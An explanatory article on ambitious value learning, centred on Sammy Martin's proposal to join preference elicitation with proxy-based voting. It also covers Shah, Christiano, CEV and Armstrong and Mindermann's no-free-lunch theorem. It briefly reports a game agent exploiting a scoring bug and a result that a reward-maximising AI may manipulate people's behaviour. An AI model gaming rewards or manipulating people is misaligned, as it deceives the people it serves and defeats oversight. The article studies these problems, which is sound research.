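# Ambitious value learning by combining preference elicitation with preference aggregation

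## What ambitious value learning asks for

Ambitious value learning is one approach to AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to act in accordance with people's intentions and values. The aim is to use evidence about people to learn a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The function has to capture what people care about so well that a highly capable AI could maximise it and make the world better for them than they could have made it themselves. Nobody has managed this. In August 2020, Sammy Martin very tentatively suggested that combining a good method of finding out each person's preferences with a good method of aggregating them might lead to such a function.

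### Utility functions and expected utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* has a convenient example. Someone is about to set off on a long walk and wonders whether to take an umbrella. The walk can end in three ways: dry with free hands, worth 10 to this walker; dry but lugging an umbrella, worth 5; or wet, worth 0. The chance of rain is 60 per cent. To find the expected utility of an act, multiply the utility of each outcome by the probability that the act leads to it, and add up the results:

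$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

Taking the umbrella gives a utility of 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home gives an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. An expected-utility maximiser picks the act with the highest expected utility, so this walker takes the umbrella.

If the three numbers are instead 8, 4 and 2, the order of the outcomes is the same, but taking the umbrella now scores 4 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so this second walker should leave it. An AI that had learned only the ranking could not tell the two walkers apart, so it also needs to know how strongly people prefer one outcome to another.

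Multiplying all of a person's utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, never changes the AI's advice. Utilities of 120, 70 and 20 therefore describe the first walker exactly as well as 10, 5 and 0. This is harmless while the AI serves one person, but it becomes a nuisance when the AI serves two.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave a reason to suppose that people have such a function. They proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms will choose as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. Two of the axioms require that the person can compare any two options and never prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Researchers disagree about whether real people come close to satisfying the axioms. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that some human values may be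 incommensurable, so that no single scale ranks them, and that people often construct their preferences from reasons and values when they face a choice, rather than consulting a finished list.

### Shah's definition

Most later discussion uses the definition from alignment researcher Rohin Shah's *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018). Shah offers ambitious value learning as a possible answer to what he calls the specification problem, which is to define the behaviour we would want from an AI system. An answer only has to define this behaviour, which is much easier than computing it, so even a wildly impractical scheme counts if it would in principle determine what the AI should do. The rest of the safety problem is getting a real machine to do it.

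Within that problem, Shah considers an AI that contains an explicit utility function and maximises its expected value. Machine-learning papers often use the term "reward function" instead, and Shah treats the two terms as interchangeable so long as the function can depend on history. A function that depends only on the final state cannot score a kept promise above a broken one if both lead to the same state. Shah assumes this model of an AI "by fiat", without arguing for it, and sees where it leads.

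Writing the function by hand is risky because small errors in a written goal can produce very bad behaviour once something optimises it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give the example of a learning agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It never finished the course because it had found a bug that let it run up a high score by crashing round in circles. Machine learning is good at using data to pick out one hypothesis from a vast number, so the proposal is to learn the function from human behaviour and then have the AI maximise it.

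### Why imitation is not enough

A system could also learn from human behaviour by copying it, and much research on inferring goals from behaviour (inverse reinforcement learning) has aimed at roughly that. At best, a copier matches the person it copies. Suppose a chess player wants to win but keeps losing her queen to the same trap. A system that copies her will lose its queen too, but one that has worked out that she is trying to win can avoid the trap.

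Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, isolated the difficulty with a thought experiment he called the easy goal inference problem. In it, you have unlimited computation and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and you have to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Better prediction doesn't help, because the table is already perfectly accurate, and an AI that acted on it would only mimic the person. To do better, the AI needs an error model, which is an account of which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. Christiano considered the problem wide open and called the error model "the main affair".

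Christiano thought a simple error model can work for driving from one point to another, where people behave more or less rationally, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

Shah argues in *Future directions for ambitious value learning* (2018) that safe methods must perform better than humans, because if they stop at the human level, economic incentives will probably push people towards unsafe methods that go beyond it. Shah also argues that the AI only needs to find a utility function good enough to be safe to maximise, rather than anyone's one true utility function, if such a thing exists.

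### What Shah takes for granted

Because the question is one of definition, Shah allows some enormous idealisations:

- unlimited computing power;
- unlimited data about how people behave;
- the ability to place a person in any simulated situation, however complicated, with false memories of the life that led up to it, and watch what they do.

These assumptions set aside at least three problems, listed by Shah, that a real system would face. The AI might act on its utility function before it has finished learning it. It might meet situations unlike those it learned from, where the learned function no longer holds (distributional shift). The learning process might also get stuck in a local minimum, a poor solution that every small adjustment makes worse. The AI's search for high-scoring actions can get stuck in the same way.

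Granting this much shows which difficulties remain. If nobody can say how to infer values from behaviour even with the complete table, then bigger computers and more data won't be enough to solve the problem.

Wei Dai objected to the third idealisation in the comments under the essay. He argued that someone with different life experiences becomes a different person with different values, so watching people through invented lives may never yield one consistent function. Shah suggested starting from the person as they are now, with their real memories, and simulating only their possible futures. But he conceded that if different experiences do lead to different values, this framework has a serious problem, and so does any other in which an AI maximises an expected utility.

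Dai then proposed learning in two stages. The first is to find out how people would like to live while they work out what they value, perhaps with time, safety and good company. The second is to learn the full utility function only from lives of that kind. Shah thought this might work, but pointed out that it assumes people are right about how they want their lives to go, even if they are wrong about everything else. Dai replied that he was almost certainly wrong about how he wanted his own life to go, too. Neither had a solution, though Shah hoped that a slightly wrong assumption might still lead to a great future.

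### One assistant, built two ways

The word "ambitious" refers to a contrast Christiano drew in *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, an essay for the website Arbital. For example, an office assistant might have a user who wants an appointment on Tuesday.

A narrowly built assistant learns that she wants the appointment on Tuesday and would rather not inconvenience anyone. If she asks it to fix a software bug, it learns that the fix should not introduce new bugs. It may correct only mistakes that she would recognise as mistakes. It does not try to learn how the appointment serves her broader goals in life.

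An ambitious version of the same assistant learns what she wants over the very long term. It might conclude that the meeting, or the job, does little for the things she most cares about, and spend the coming months on subgoals she would never have chosen. In the extreme case Christiano describes, it could keep pursuing her goals if she died tomorrow, and could rebuild the kind of civilisation we would want if humanity disappeared.

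Ambitious value learning requires answers to questions that people can hardly answer, such as how to weigh their own welfare against other people's, which creatures matter, and what to think about the size of future populations or technologies that nobody has foreseen. Christiano notes that people's answers to even simple questions like these are often inconsistent, and he doubts that a unified "what I want" exists in many of these cases. He also expects the narrow approach to go further than it first appears to, though he grants that it may not solve the problem that ultimately matters.

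Shah draws the line a little differently. In *What is narrow value learning?* (2019), he counts as narrow any method that produces the behaviour we want within some domain, whether or not the system represents preferences at all. Narrow systems can exceed human performance, because a supervisor can often judge a performance that she couldn't give herself. The domain can be small, such as learning which food someone likes, or large, such as learning their life goals and helping achieve them. If it included every possible situation, narrow and ambitious value learning would be nearly the same. In practice, they differ in how far the AI must go beyond anything the person has done, said or checked.

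### Finding out what one person wants

Elicitation is finding out one person's preferences from what they do, say or approve of. Shah's "behaviour" already includes speech as well as action.

The main obstacle is bias, which here means a systematic gap between what a person does or says and what would best serve that person's preferences. Random errors are less of a worry because they tend to cancel out over many observations. Biases consistently skew the evidence in the same direction, so an AI that treats them as noise will grow more confident in the wrong conclusion. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2020), Shah gave the example of hyperbolic discounting, in which people give the future less weight than seems rational.

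In a common version of the model, a sum of money *A* that arrives after *D* days feels worth *A*/(1 + *kD*), where *k* measures impatience. Suppose *k* is 0.2 and someone can choose between £100 in 30 days and £110 in 31. The first feels worth about £14.30 and the second about £15.30, so they choose to wait for the larger sum. If they are asked again after 30 days, the choice is between £100 today and £110 tomorrow. The £110 now feels worth only about £91.70, so they take the £100.

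The record contains both choices, and nothing in it marks either one as a mistake. Most people would say the earlier, calmer choice shows what this person wants and the later one was a lapse, but whoever builds the AI has to add that judgement. Judgements like this are called normative assumptions. They concern what counts as a preference, a mistake or a fair compromise, and no observation can settle them. The term comes from Armstrong and Mindermann, who use it for the assumptions about a person's goals or planning that an AI needs but cannot deduce from watching that person.

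### More than one person

In a thought experiment, Shah puts "a human" into simulated situations to try to learn what "humans" care about. Going from one human to many requires a second step, aggregation, which turns many people's preferences into one decision or ranking.

Suppose an AI has to decide what a town should do with an empty lot, and only Alice and Bob care. Alice gives a park 10 and a car park 0. Bob gives the park 0 and the car park 6. Even if elicitation has gone perfectly, the AI still needs a way to combine their preferences. If it adds up the numbers, the park wins by 10 to 6. But Bob's scale is arbitrary, just like the walker's. Doubling his numbers would describe exactly the same preferences, yet the car park would then win by 12 to 10. Philosophers call this the problem of interpersonal utility comparisons. Bob's choices about his own life don't determine how many of his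 units equal one of Alice's, so adding up their numbers requires a further normative assumption.

Aggregation isn't enough on its own either. If the AI has mistaken one of Bob's bad habits for something he values, even the fairest rule will produce a compromise that gives weight to a value Bob doesn't hold.

*Social choice ethics in artificial intelligence* (Baum, 2020) splits the design of an AI that follows society's views into three sets of decisions: whose views to include (standing), how to identify them (measurement) and how to combine them (aggregation). Measurement is the same task as elicitation. Standing has to be decided before the other two, and neither learning Bob's preferences more accurately nor choosing a better voting rule will settle whether a child or a foreigner gets a say about the lot.

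Developers of language models already face a version of this. In the usual method, people compare pairs of the model's answers and pick the better one. The developers then fit a single scoring function to these choices and train the model to score well on it. As Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, this treats disagreement between the judges as noise around a shared truth. Where the judges really disagree, fitting the score aggregates their preferences, even if nobody intended it to. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls this "the hidden ballot in the loss function" (the loss function is the formula that training minimises).

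Halpern and colleagues also point out that the score has to generalise from a small sample to answers, questions and people outside it, and that strong optimisation can magnify errors that looked minor when the developers fitted the score. Ambitious value learning would require much more generalisation and much stronger optimisation.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to the goal itself. They argue that even a well-made aggregate of preferences may fail to track what is valuable or acceptable, and that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to each system's role and agreed on by the people affected. Someone who accepts this view has little reason to want the aggregate, but anyone who still wants it would need all of the following.

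### What a full solution would have to deliver

1. For each person, a utility function that records strengths of preference as well as their order, and that still gives sensible answers in situations nobody has faced.
2. An account of people's mistakes, with its normative assumptions in plain view. The method should be robust to errors in them: if one is somewhat wrong, the result should stay nearly the same, and acceptable.
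3. A decision about whose preferences count.
4. A way of combining the preferences of people who disagree, including either a defensible way to compare strengths between persons or a rule that does without such comparisons.
5. A final function that is safe to maximise, meaning that a very capable optimiser could push on it hard without turning its remaining errors into disasters.
6. Outside Shah's idealised setting, a way to get all this from limited data and computing power, and to keep the AI from acting on a half-learned function in the meantime.

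## The proposal to join elicitation and aggregation

Sammy Martin made the suggestion in the comments under Stuart Armstrong's post *Learning human preferences: optimistic and pessimistic scenarios*, published on 18 August 2020. Armstrong, whose work with Mindermann introduced the term "normative assumption", asked how much outside help a machine needs to tell a person's preferences from their biases. In the optimistic scenario, people label a few examples as biases and the machine generalises correctly from them. In the pessimistic one, preferences, beliefs and biases are too tangled for a few labels to separate.

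Martin replied that some of the help could come from a second kind of evidence. People often disapprove of things they do, so comparing their actions with what they approve of might show where they are biased. Martin later added that aggregation also seems to need many strong normative assumptions, and that a more complicated voting process might reduce them in the same way. Martin wrote "very speculatively" that if you can combine a robust elicitation method that has few built-in assumptions with a similarly robust aggregation method, "you're on your way to a full solution to ambitious value learning".

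Martin, posting as SDM, sketched the fuller plan in a note in *SDM's Shortform*, a running page of short pieces on the alignment research website Alignment Forum. Martin ran no experiments for it.

### The procedure, followed through a hospital

Martin's example of a medium-sized problem was an AI that governs a hospital's operations. Suppose the hospital often has more patients who need intensive care than it has beds, and the AI has to decide who gets the next one. It could admit the sickest first, admit those most likely to benefit, go by waiting time or draw lots. The hospital wants the choice to reflect the values of its staff and patients.

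The AI starts by eliciting each person's preferences. One of the consultants tends to give a free bed to a patient from her own ward, even when someone sicker is waiting in the emergency department. But when the AI later describes such cases to her without names, she approves of giving the bed to the sicker patient. Martin assumes that her preferences are the same when she acts and when she approves, so the mismatch must come from a bias in either her actions or her approvals.

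Seeing a patient she knows may distort her choices on the ward, or she may really believe that doctors owe more to their own patients and give the impartial answer because it sounds better. The gap between her choices and her answer doesn't show which explanation is right. Someone has to add a normative assumption, for instance by labelling a few cases like hers as mistakes, and the AI extends the labels to new cases. This produces a reward model, a learned function that scores outcomes as she would score them without the bias.

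The designers then build her a proxy agent, a program that votes according to her reward model, and do the same for everyone else. Martin notes that they could also make the proxies more capable at this stage, as long as each still serves its own person's aims. The consultant has no time to work out how four admission rules would affect the ward over a year, but her proxy might be able to. Martin compares the arrangement to liquid democracy, in which voters can delegate their vote to someone they trust.

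Next, the proxies vote on the rules, see the result and vote again. If the lottery comes last, the proxies that backed it can switch to whichever of the leading rules their people dislike least. That may put a different rule in the lead, and other proxies may change their ballots in response. The proxies learn by trial and error (reinforcement learning) which ballots lead to high-scoring results. Martin treats this kind of strategic voting as "an opportunity to reach stable outcomes", although designers of voting systems usually try to prevent it.

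The voting ends when one rule is clearly ahead and stays ahead in further rounds. The winning rule might be to admit the patients most likely to benefit, and to use waiting time to break ties. The AI then allocates beds by that rule.

Someone first has to decide who gets a proxy and which rules are on the ballot. If the managers leave out the lottery, voting cannot add it.

### What was new in it

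Other researchers had already joined elicitation to aggregation. Conitzer (2023) describes a 2018 method by Noothigattu and colleagues for deciding dilemmas involving self-driving cars. Each voter compares a few dozen pairs of accidents that differ in features such as the number, age and health of the victims. The system learns a model of each voter from these answers, merges the models into one summary, and uses it to decide dilemmas as they come up.

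Martin discusses a similar study on kidney exchanges, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors with one another. People compared patient profiles two at a time. The researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, which treats each comparison as a contest between two players, to give every profile a weight for the matching algorithm. In their simulations, the weights made a large difference to patient–donor pairs that few others could usefully swap with, and little difference to the rest.

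Martin doubted that such a simple statistical method could combine strengths of preference over a continuous range of actions. Martin therefore added approval as a second source of evidence and used repeated voting instead of a single formula. For the voting, Martin relied on a recent simulation with very simple learning agents, and called it little more than a proof of concept.

Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* presents Habermolt, a later system with much the same structure as Martin's outline. It is a public platform that gives each person an AI agent, which learns the person's views, deliberates with the other agents and returns to the person for correction. Martin's outline doesn't include this last step, so the consultant can't tell her proxy that it has misunderstood her.

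### The argument in five premises

Martin didn't set the argument out formally, but it comes down to five claims.

1. *Finding out what a person prefers requires normative assumptions.* *Three anchorings* describes three situations in which chocolates differ by one detail and people price them differently. In one case the difference is clearly a bias, in another it is clearly a preference, and in the third it is debatable. A proof that the same behaviour fits many different sets of preferences would support the premise. A method that recovered preferences without any human judgement about what counts as a mistake would sink it.

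2. *Richer evidence about a person reduces the number of assumptions.* Martin considered the size of the saving an empirical question. Researchers could look for it in simulated people, whose preferences they know because they wrote them. A system that sees both actions and approval should then need fewer labelled mistakes than one that sees only actions. The premise fails if people approve of the same biased choices they make, because the second channel then only repeats the first. It also fails if the system needs just as many new assumptions about how approval goes wrong.

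3. *Combining people's preferences requires normative assumptions too.* The main support is mathematical. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, uses Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to explain why no voting rule is perfect once there are three or more options. Designers have to give up some desirable property, and the theorems don't tell them which one. This would matter little in practice if all the sensible rules picked the same winner, as they might where people nearly agree.

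4. *A richer voting process reduces the number of those assumptions.* If many different voting rules led to the same acceptable winner after enough rounds, the choice of rule would matter less. But if the winner changes with the starting ballots or with the way the proxies learn, whoever picks those settings is making the same normative choice in a place where fewer people will notice it.

5. *Joining the two methods brings a full solution closer.* To test this, researchers would have to run the whole chain with proxies that contain realistic mistakes, and compare the result with what a simpler method makes of the same data. The premise is in trouble if small errors in the proxies grow during the voting.

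Whether a method makes "fewer" assumptions depends partly on how they are written: "people mean what they approve of, except when they are tired" could be one assumption or two. It is more useful to ask how much the result changes when an assumption is somewhat wrong. The slides for Stanford's course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* also treat every technical choice in preference learning as a choice about fairness. Even the method for picking the next question determines who gets asked. On that view, a more elaborate method could add more value judgements than it removes.

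The last premise doesn't follow from the other four. A method with two assumptions is worse than one with ten if one of the two is badly wrong. A vote picks a winner from a list, whereas ambitious value learning needs a function that scores every possible outcome. The premise also assumes that an AI serving many people should maximise their combined preferences. This is one of four theses that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues find behind much alignment work and reject.

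### Coherent extrapolated volition

Martin called the procedure the closest practical approximation to "a CEV of a group of people" that anyone could build with methods close to current ones. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal for what a superintelligent AI should aim at, from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation. Yudkowsky introduces it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) with an example. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's "volition", in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

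In a harder case, Fred decides to murder Steve. He says his reason is that Steve hurts people, but his real reason is that he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would leave the murder out of Fred's volition, since a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by it.

CEV extends this to all of humanity. Roughly, the AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were and had grown up further together. It should act only where these extrapolated wishes agree. Agreement depends on strength as well as numbers, so a weak and muddled preference held by 60 per cent of people might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10 per cent. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account, gives the example of people who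 all want to avoid being eaten by a paperclip-making machine but disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should stop the machine but not intervene over the toppings.

Yudkowsky meant CEV only as an "initial dynamic", a starting process that works out what process people would want instead and can then replace itself. His reason was that programmers make mistakes, and if they permanently fix the rules for how people's wishes interact, they have to get those rules exactly right on the first try. He objected even to an AI that grants each person their own wish, because people who regretted that arrangement could not collectively undo it.

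He had to apply the same test to his own essay, which contains rules for how much agreement the AI needs before it acts. He later describes these rules as only a guess about the kind of world people might choose to live in, because a society that has to compromise on everything will find it almost impossible to drop the rule requiring compromise.

### Fixing the voting method in advance

Martin called the idealised result of the 2020 procedure the coherent extrapolated framework (CEF). The designers choose a voting method beforehand, and the process extrapolates from it, counting everyone's preferences equally in the way the method specifies. Martin accepted that the outcome might therefore differ from humanity's CEV.

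The name dates from 2019, when Martin ranked proposals by how much they settle in advance. At one end, programmers write the utility function by hand. Martin put ambitious value learning close to that end, taking it to mean that programmers choose an ethical theory that determines how the AI weighs people against one another. CEV was near the other end. Martin saw a large gap between ambitious value learning and CEV, and wanted to fill it with a method that would commit to an account of what values are but not to a particular ethical theory.

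A fixed method is attractive because people can build and test it. Arbital describes CEV as far too difficult for anyone's first attempt at a very capable AI, partly because even "know more" is complicated and full of value judgements. *Coherent extrapolated dreaming* argues that we lack a theory of what in a person can become wiser, and that CEV doesn't supply one. CEF doesn't need such a theory as long as the proxies only correct for biases. But once designers make a proxy cleverer than the consultant it represents, they need to know which changes would stop it from representing her.

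The danger is that a method can look fair and still contain a terrible flaw. In a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with finding one in a proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Delegates bargain over what to do, and the fallback if they fail to agree is to make one of them dictator at random. Now suppose that 1 per cent of people sincerely want to create a hell for everybody else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If talks break down, the others face a 1 per cent chance of −100 and, at best, a 99 per cent chance of +1:

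$$0.01 \times (-100) + 0.99 \times 1 = -0.01$$

This is worse than getting nothing, which has a value of zero. They would therefore do better to give the 1 per cent everything in return for being left alone. Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should start from this fallback. He added that anyone who might have missed the problem, possibly including himself, isn't reliably clever enough to implement CEV.

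Martin's plan doesn't use that fallback, but its designers could make an equally serious mistake in choosing a voting method. A hospital that discovers such a mistake can change its method the next month, but people living under an AI that controls the whole future may not be able to. A fixed method is therefore much easier to defend for allocating hospital beds than for the ambitious version of the project.

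### Is it too early to work on aggregation?

In 2020 researchers were putting far more effort into elicitation than into aggregation, and some thought elicitation should come first. In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, Christiano says his impression is that most practitioners don't treat the ambitious problem "even as a long-term research goal". He also explains why a narrow assistant might be enough for a long time. It could help its user stay in control of AI systems, gain resources and better understand what she wants, and it could keep asking questions as circumstances change. It could also remove some errors from her deliberation without first having to know her deepest values.

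In 2019, Shah described a more optimistic version of this to Martin. Perhaps everyone gets an AI that serves them faithfully, the world becomes rich, and people then work out together what they care about. Nobody would need to design an aggregation method beforehand. Yudkowsky, who was impatient for a different reason, compared arguing about what an AI should value, before anyone knows how to give it values, to planning the victory party before the revolution.

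Martin thought Christiano's view had a lot of merit, but people had stretched it into a claim that all work on aggregation must wait for reliable elicitation. An AI that runs a hospital, or serves a hundred people who disagree, needs a sensible way to trade off people's preferences even if nobody wants it to rule the world. A preliminary solution is enough for that, and Martin thought only a single AI with a decisive advantage over everyone else would need a final, provably correct one.

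Martin also warned that a system built to learn one person's preferences may fail when its designers apply it to a group, because the group is unlike anything it was trained on. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, had persuaded some people that very capable AI might arrive sooner than expected. If so, developers might have to combine preferences using something like existing deep learning before perfecting elicitation.

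Martin has the stronger argument on the smaller-scale problem. Shah's approach leaves open what happens when two people's faithful assistants both try to get the same bed this afternoon. Aggregation has also become ordinary course material. Stanford teaches it as part of learning from preferences, and connects the Borda count, a voting rule that awards points by rank, with Direct Preference Optimization, a method of training language models on people's choices. Developers of language models already aggregate preferences. None of this makes a utility function for all humanity urgent, and Christiano's doubts about that still carry weight.

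### What Martin left unsolved

Martin presented neither half as a complete solution, and was open about what was missing:

- Apart from the possible help from a second channel, all the usual problems of learning one person's preferences remain.
- People still have to tell the system what counts as a bias, and nobody knows how much less of this labelling two channels would require.
- Researchers first need to check whether systems trained on actions and systems trained on approval end up behaving differently. If they don't, there is no gap to learn from.
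- In Armstrong's pessimistic scenario, some biases resemble preferences more than they resemble other biases. Martin expected the comparison to help a little even then, unless people's preferences and beliefs shift between acting and approving more than their biases do.
- Someone has to find out by experiment, perhaps with purely artificial voters, which voting methods give sensible results when learning agents use them repeatedly.
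- Equal weight for everyone's preferences, and the voting method itself, are normative assumptions that the procedure can't remove.

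## Why behaviour alone does not reveal preferences

Martin's first premise is that finding out what a person prefers requires normative assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann proved this for cases where the only evidence is behaviour. They also showed that the usual remedy, favouring simpler explanations, doesn't help.

### One policy, many explanations

Their model splits a person into two parts. The reward function $R$ records what she wants, by giving every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner $p$ turns what she wants into what she does, and it contains all her skill, habits and biases. Together they produce her policy $\pi$, the complete list of what she would do in every situation:

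$$p(R) = \pi$$

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the AI knows the policy $\pi$ perfectly, along with how the world responds to each action, so observing more behaviour would teach it nothing. It must infer the reward function $R$ from this knowledge, but every pair of planner and reward function that yields $\pi$ fits the evidence equally well.

Their "no free lunch" theorem is that for any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to $\pi$. One such planner ignores the reward function and always outputs $\pi$, which proves the theorem. So even complete knowledge of someone's behaviour does not rule out any reward function.

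Suppose Ruth takes cake over salad whenever she has the choice. Here are three explanations:

| Explanation | Cake | Salad | How she chooses | What an AI should serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational cake-lover | 1 | 0 | takes the higher number | cake |
| Perfectly anti-rational salad-lover | −1 | 0 | takes the lower number | salad |
| Indifferent creature of habit | 0 | 0 | takes cake whatever the numbers | either |

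All three explanations predict that Ruth will choose cake, today and at every future meal. Asking her doesn't settle which one is right, because her answer is also behaviour. If she likes salad but reliably acts against her own preferences, she will also say that she hates it.

The anti-rational explanation is implausible, and Armstrong and Mindermann don't argue that it is true. But the data don't exclude it, so rejecting it requires a further assumption. It is much harder to dismiss the explanation that Ruth wants to eat salad for her health but gives in whenever there is cake in front of her, and her friends could easily disagree about whether it is right.

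### Why simplicity does not help

Many explanations fit any set of data, and scientists usually favour the simplest. Other no-free-lunch theorems in machine learning no longer apply once you assume that simple patterns are more likely. Armstrong and Mindermann tried the same approach with planner–reward pairs, measuring a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it (its Kolmogorov complexity).

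1. Every pair that fits contains the policy, since running the planner on the reward function produces it. That takes only a little extra code, so no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself.
2. The three explanations in the table are barely longer than that minimum. Given Ruth's policy, a short instruction is enough to add "always do this and want nothing", or "want exactly what this policy does, and pick the best". The anti-rational version needs two extra minus signs.
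3. Now take the correct pair, whatever it is. Reverse all of Ruth's wants, and reverse the planner so that it turns them back before acting. She behaves exactly as before, and the program has hardly grown. Simplicity therefore can't tell what Ruth wants from its exact opposite.
4. The pair that most people would call reasonable is probably longer than the ones in the table, because it has to describe her mistakes in detail.

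The fourth step needs some defending. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of their social security numbers, changed how much people would pay for goods. A reasonable account of those people has to include the size of this effect, why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how strong it is in each person. The programs for the rational cake-lover and the creature of habit can leave all of this out, because the cake-lover makes no mistakes and the creature of habit wants nothing that she could fail to get.

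Steps 1 to 3 are proven, assuming the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. This assumption matters because anyone could design a language to give the right answer the code "00", and researchers have no agreed test for whether a language is reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann offer step 4 only as a conjecture because they can't define a "reasonable" pair precisely. If they could, they would probably have solved the problem already.

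If the conjecture is right, preferring simpler explanations makes the problem worse. The standard way of doing this halves an explanation's starting probability for each extra bit of program. If the reasonable account of Ruth is 50 bits longer than the one that treats her as a creature of habit, it starts out about a quadrillion times less likely. Both accounts fit her behaviour perfectly, so no amount of observation will close the gap.

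Armstrong and Mindermann also considered some repairs. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes the three explanations in the table, but it allows mixtures, such as a Ruth who acts out of habit on weekdays and is a rational cake-lover at weekends.

### What a wrong guess can cost

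The regret of a policy is the difference between the best result available and the result that the policy gets, measured by the true reward function:

$$\operatorname{Reg}(\pi, R) = V^{*}_{R} - V^{\pi}_{R}$$

Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem from Everitt and colleagues (2017) about agents that have no information about the true reward function. Whatever such an agent does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest possible regret.

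A robot serves Ruth one meal, either cake or salad. Cake may be worth 1 to her and salad −1, or the other way round. If the robot serves cake with probability $q$, its expected regret is $2(1-q)$ in the first case and $2q$ in the second. At least one of these is always 1 or more, and the largest possible regret is 2, so no choice of $q$ guarantees a lower expected regret than tossing a coin.

The theorem shows that behaviour alone doesn't rule out any conceivable reward function. This is a worst case over all of them, and no sensible designer would treat them as equally likely.

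An AI that can influence people can also go wrong by manipulating their behaviour. If a manipulative advertisement gets someone to buy a product, she may have wanted it, or the advertisement may have overridden what she wanted, and the purchase is consistent with both. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an AI maximising expected reward may choose to manipulate her into behaving as if she wanted something very easy to provide. If the AI assigns even a small probability to the theory that she now really wants this thing, the expected gain can outweigh the loss.

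### The milder problem when people are rational

Assuming that Ruth is rational gets rid of the anti-rational salad-lover and the creature of habit. Some ambiguity remains, but it is much easier to deal with. As with the walker and the umbrella, multiplying all her rewards by a positive number changes nothing that she does. Beyond this, according to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behaviour identifies a reward function only up to a "potential". This is an arbitrary number $h(s)$ attached to each state $s$. The following reward function leads to exactly the same behaviour as $r$:

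$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,h(s') - h(s)$$

Here $a$ is an action, $s'$ is the next state and $\beta$ is the weight on the future. Roughly, Ruth receives a bonus when she enters a state and loses it when she leaves.

Suppose Ruth walks to work, and getting there is worth 10 to her. She can turn right along the high street, or left through the park, where the mud reduces her reward by 1. She turns right, because 10 is more than 9. Now suppose a second reward function adds a potential of 4 to the park, so that she gains 4 when she enters and loses 4 when she leaves. The walk is short enough to ignore discounting, so the park route is still worth 4 − 1 − 4 + 10 = 9. An AI that has only watched these walks can't tell the two reward functions apart.

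Then the council closes the park and diverts the left turn down an alley, where potholes reduce her reward by 2. Under her real reward function, going left is now worth 8, so she should still turn right. But the false function still adds 4 for turning left and no longer subtracts it later, so that route is worth 4 − 2 + 10 = 12. An AI that had learned the false function would send her down the alley.

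Watching Ruth for one more morning would have corrected the mistake, because she turns right. Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that two environments are enough to determine a rational agent's rewards up to a constant, provided the same actions have sufficiently different effects in each. But a second environment does not rule out the anti-rational planner. It predicts that Ruth will act against her preferences in the park, in the alley and everywhere else, and its predictions match what she does.

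### What economists assume

Economists have studied a closely related problem, dynamic discrete choice, since the 1980s. They infer people's preferences from sequences of decisions, such as when to trade in a car, and use those preferences to predict the effects of a new tax. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review this work alongside its machine-learning counterpart and find that the two fields use nearly the same mathematics.

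The basic step turns frequencies into differences in value. If $Q(s,a)$ is the value of an action including everything that follows from it, then in the standard model

$$\log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a' \mid s)} = Q(s,a) - Q(s,a')$$

A commuter who takes the bus on 73 per cent of days and drives on the other 27 per cent therefore values the bus about 1 unit more than driving. We can't tell from her choices whether the bus and driving are worth 5 and 4 or −2 and −3. The formula also depends on the assumption that her choices vary from day to day because of random changes in her tastes, and that these changes follow one particular distribution.

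Economists need more assumptions to get from these differences to rewards. They often treat how much people discount the future as known. They also commonly assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs about the consequences of their actions are correct. Even then, there are more unknown rewards than independent choice frequencies. With ten states and three actions, there are 30 unknown rewards but only 20 independent frequencies, because the three frequencies in each state must add up to one. One way to make up the missing ten is to pick an "anchor action" in each state and treat its reward as known.

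The anchor is sometimes plausible. Lee and colleagues (2026), for example, assumed that readers of online serial fiction get a payoff of zero when they stop reading. But Rawat and Rust call this kind of assumption "far from innocuous". If the anchor is wrong, the model can still fit the observed choices perfectly while getting the rewards wrong, and its predictions for a new situation may fail. They add that some predictions are the same under every reward function that fits the choices, so the ambiguity doesn't affect those predictions.

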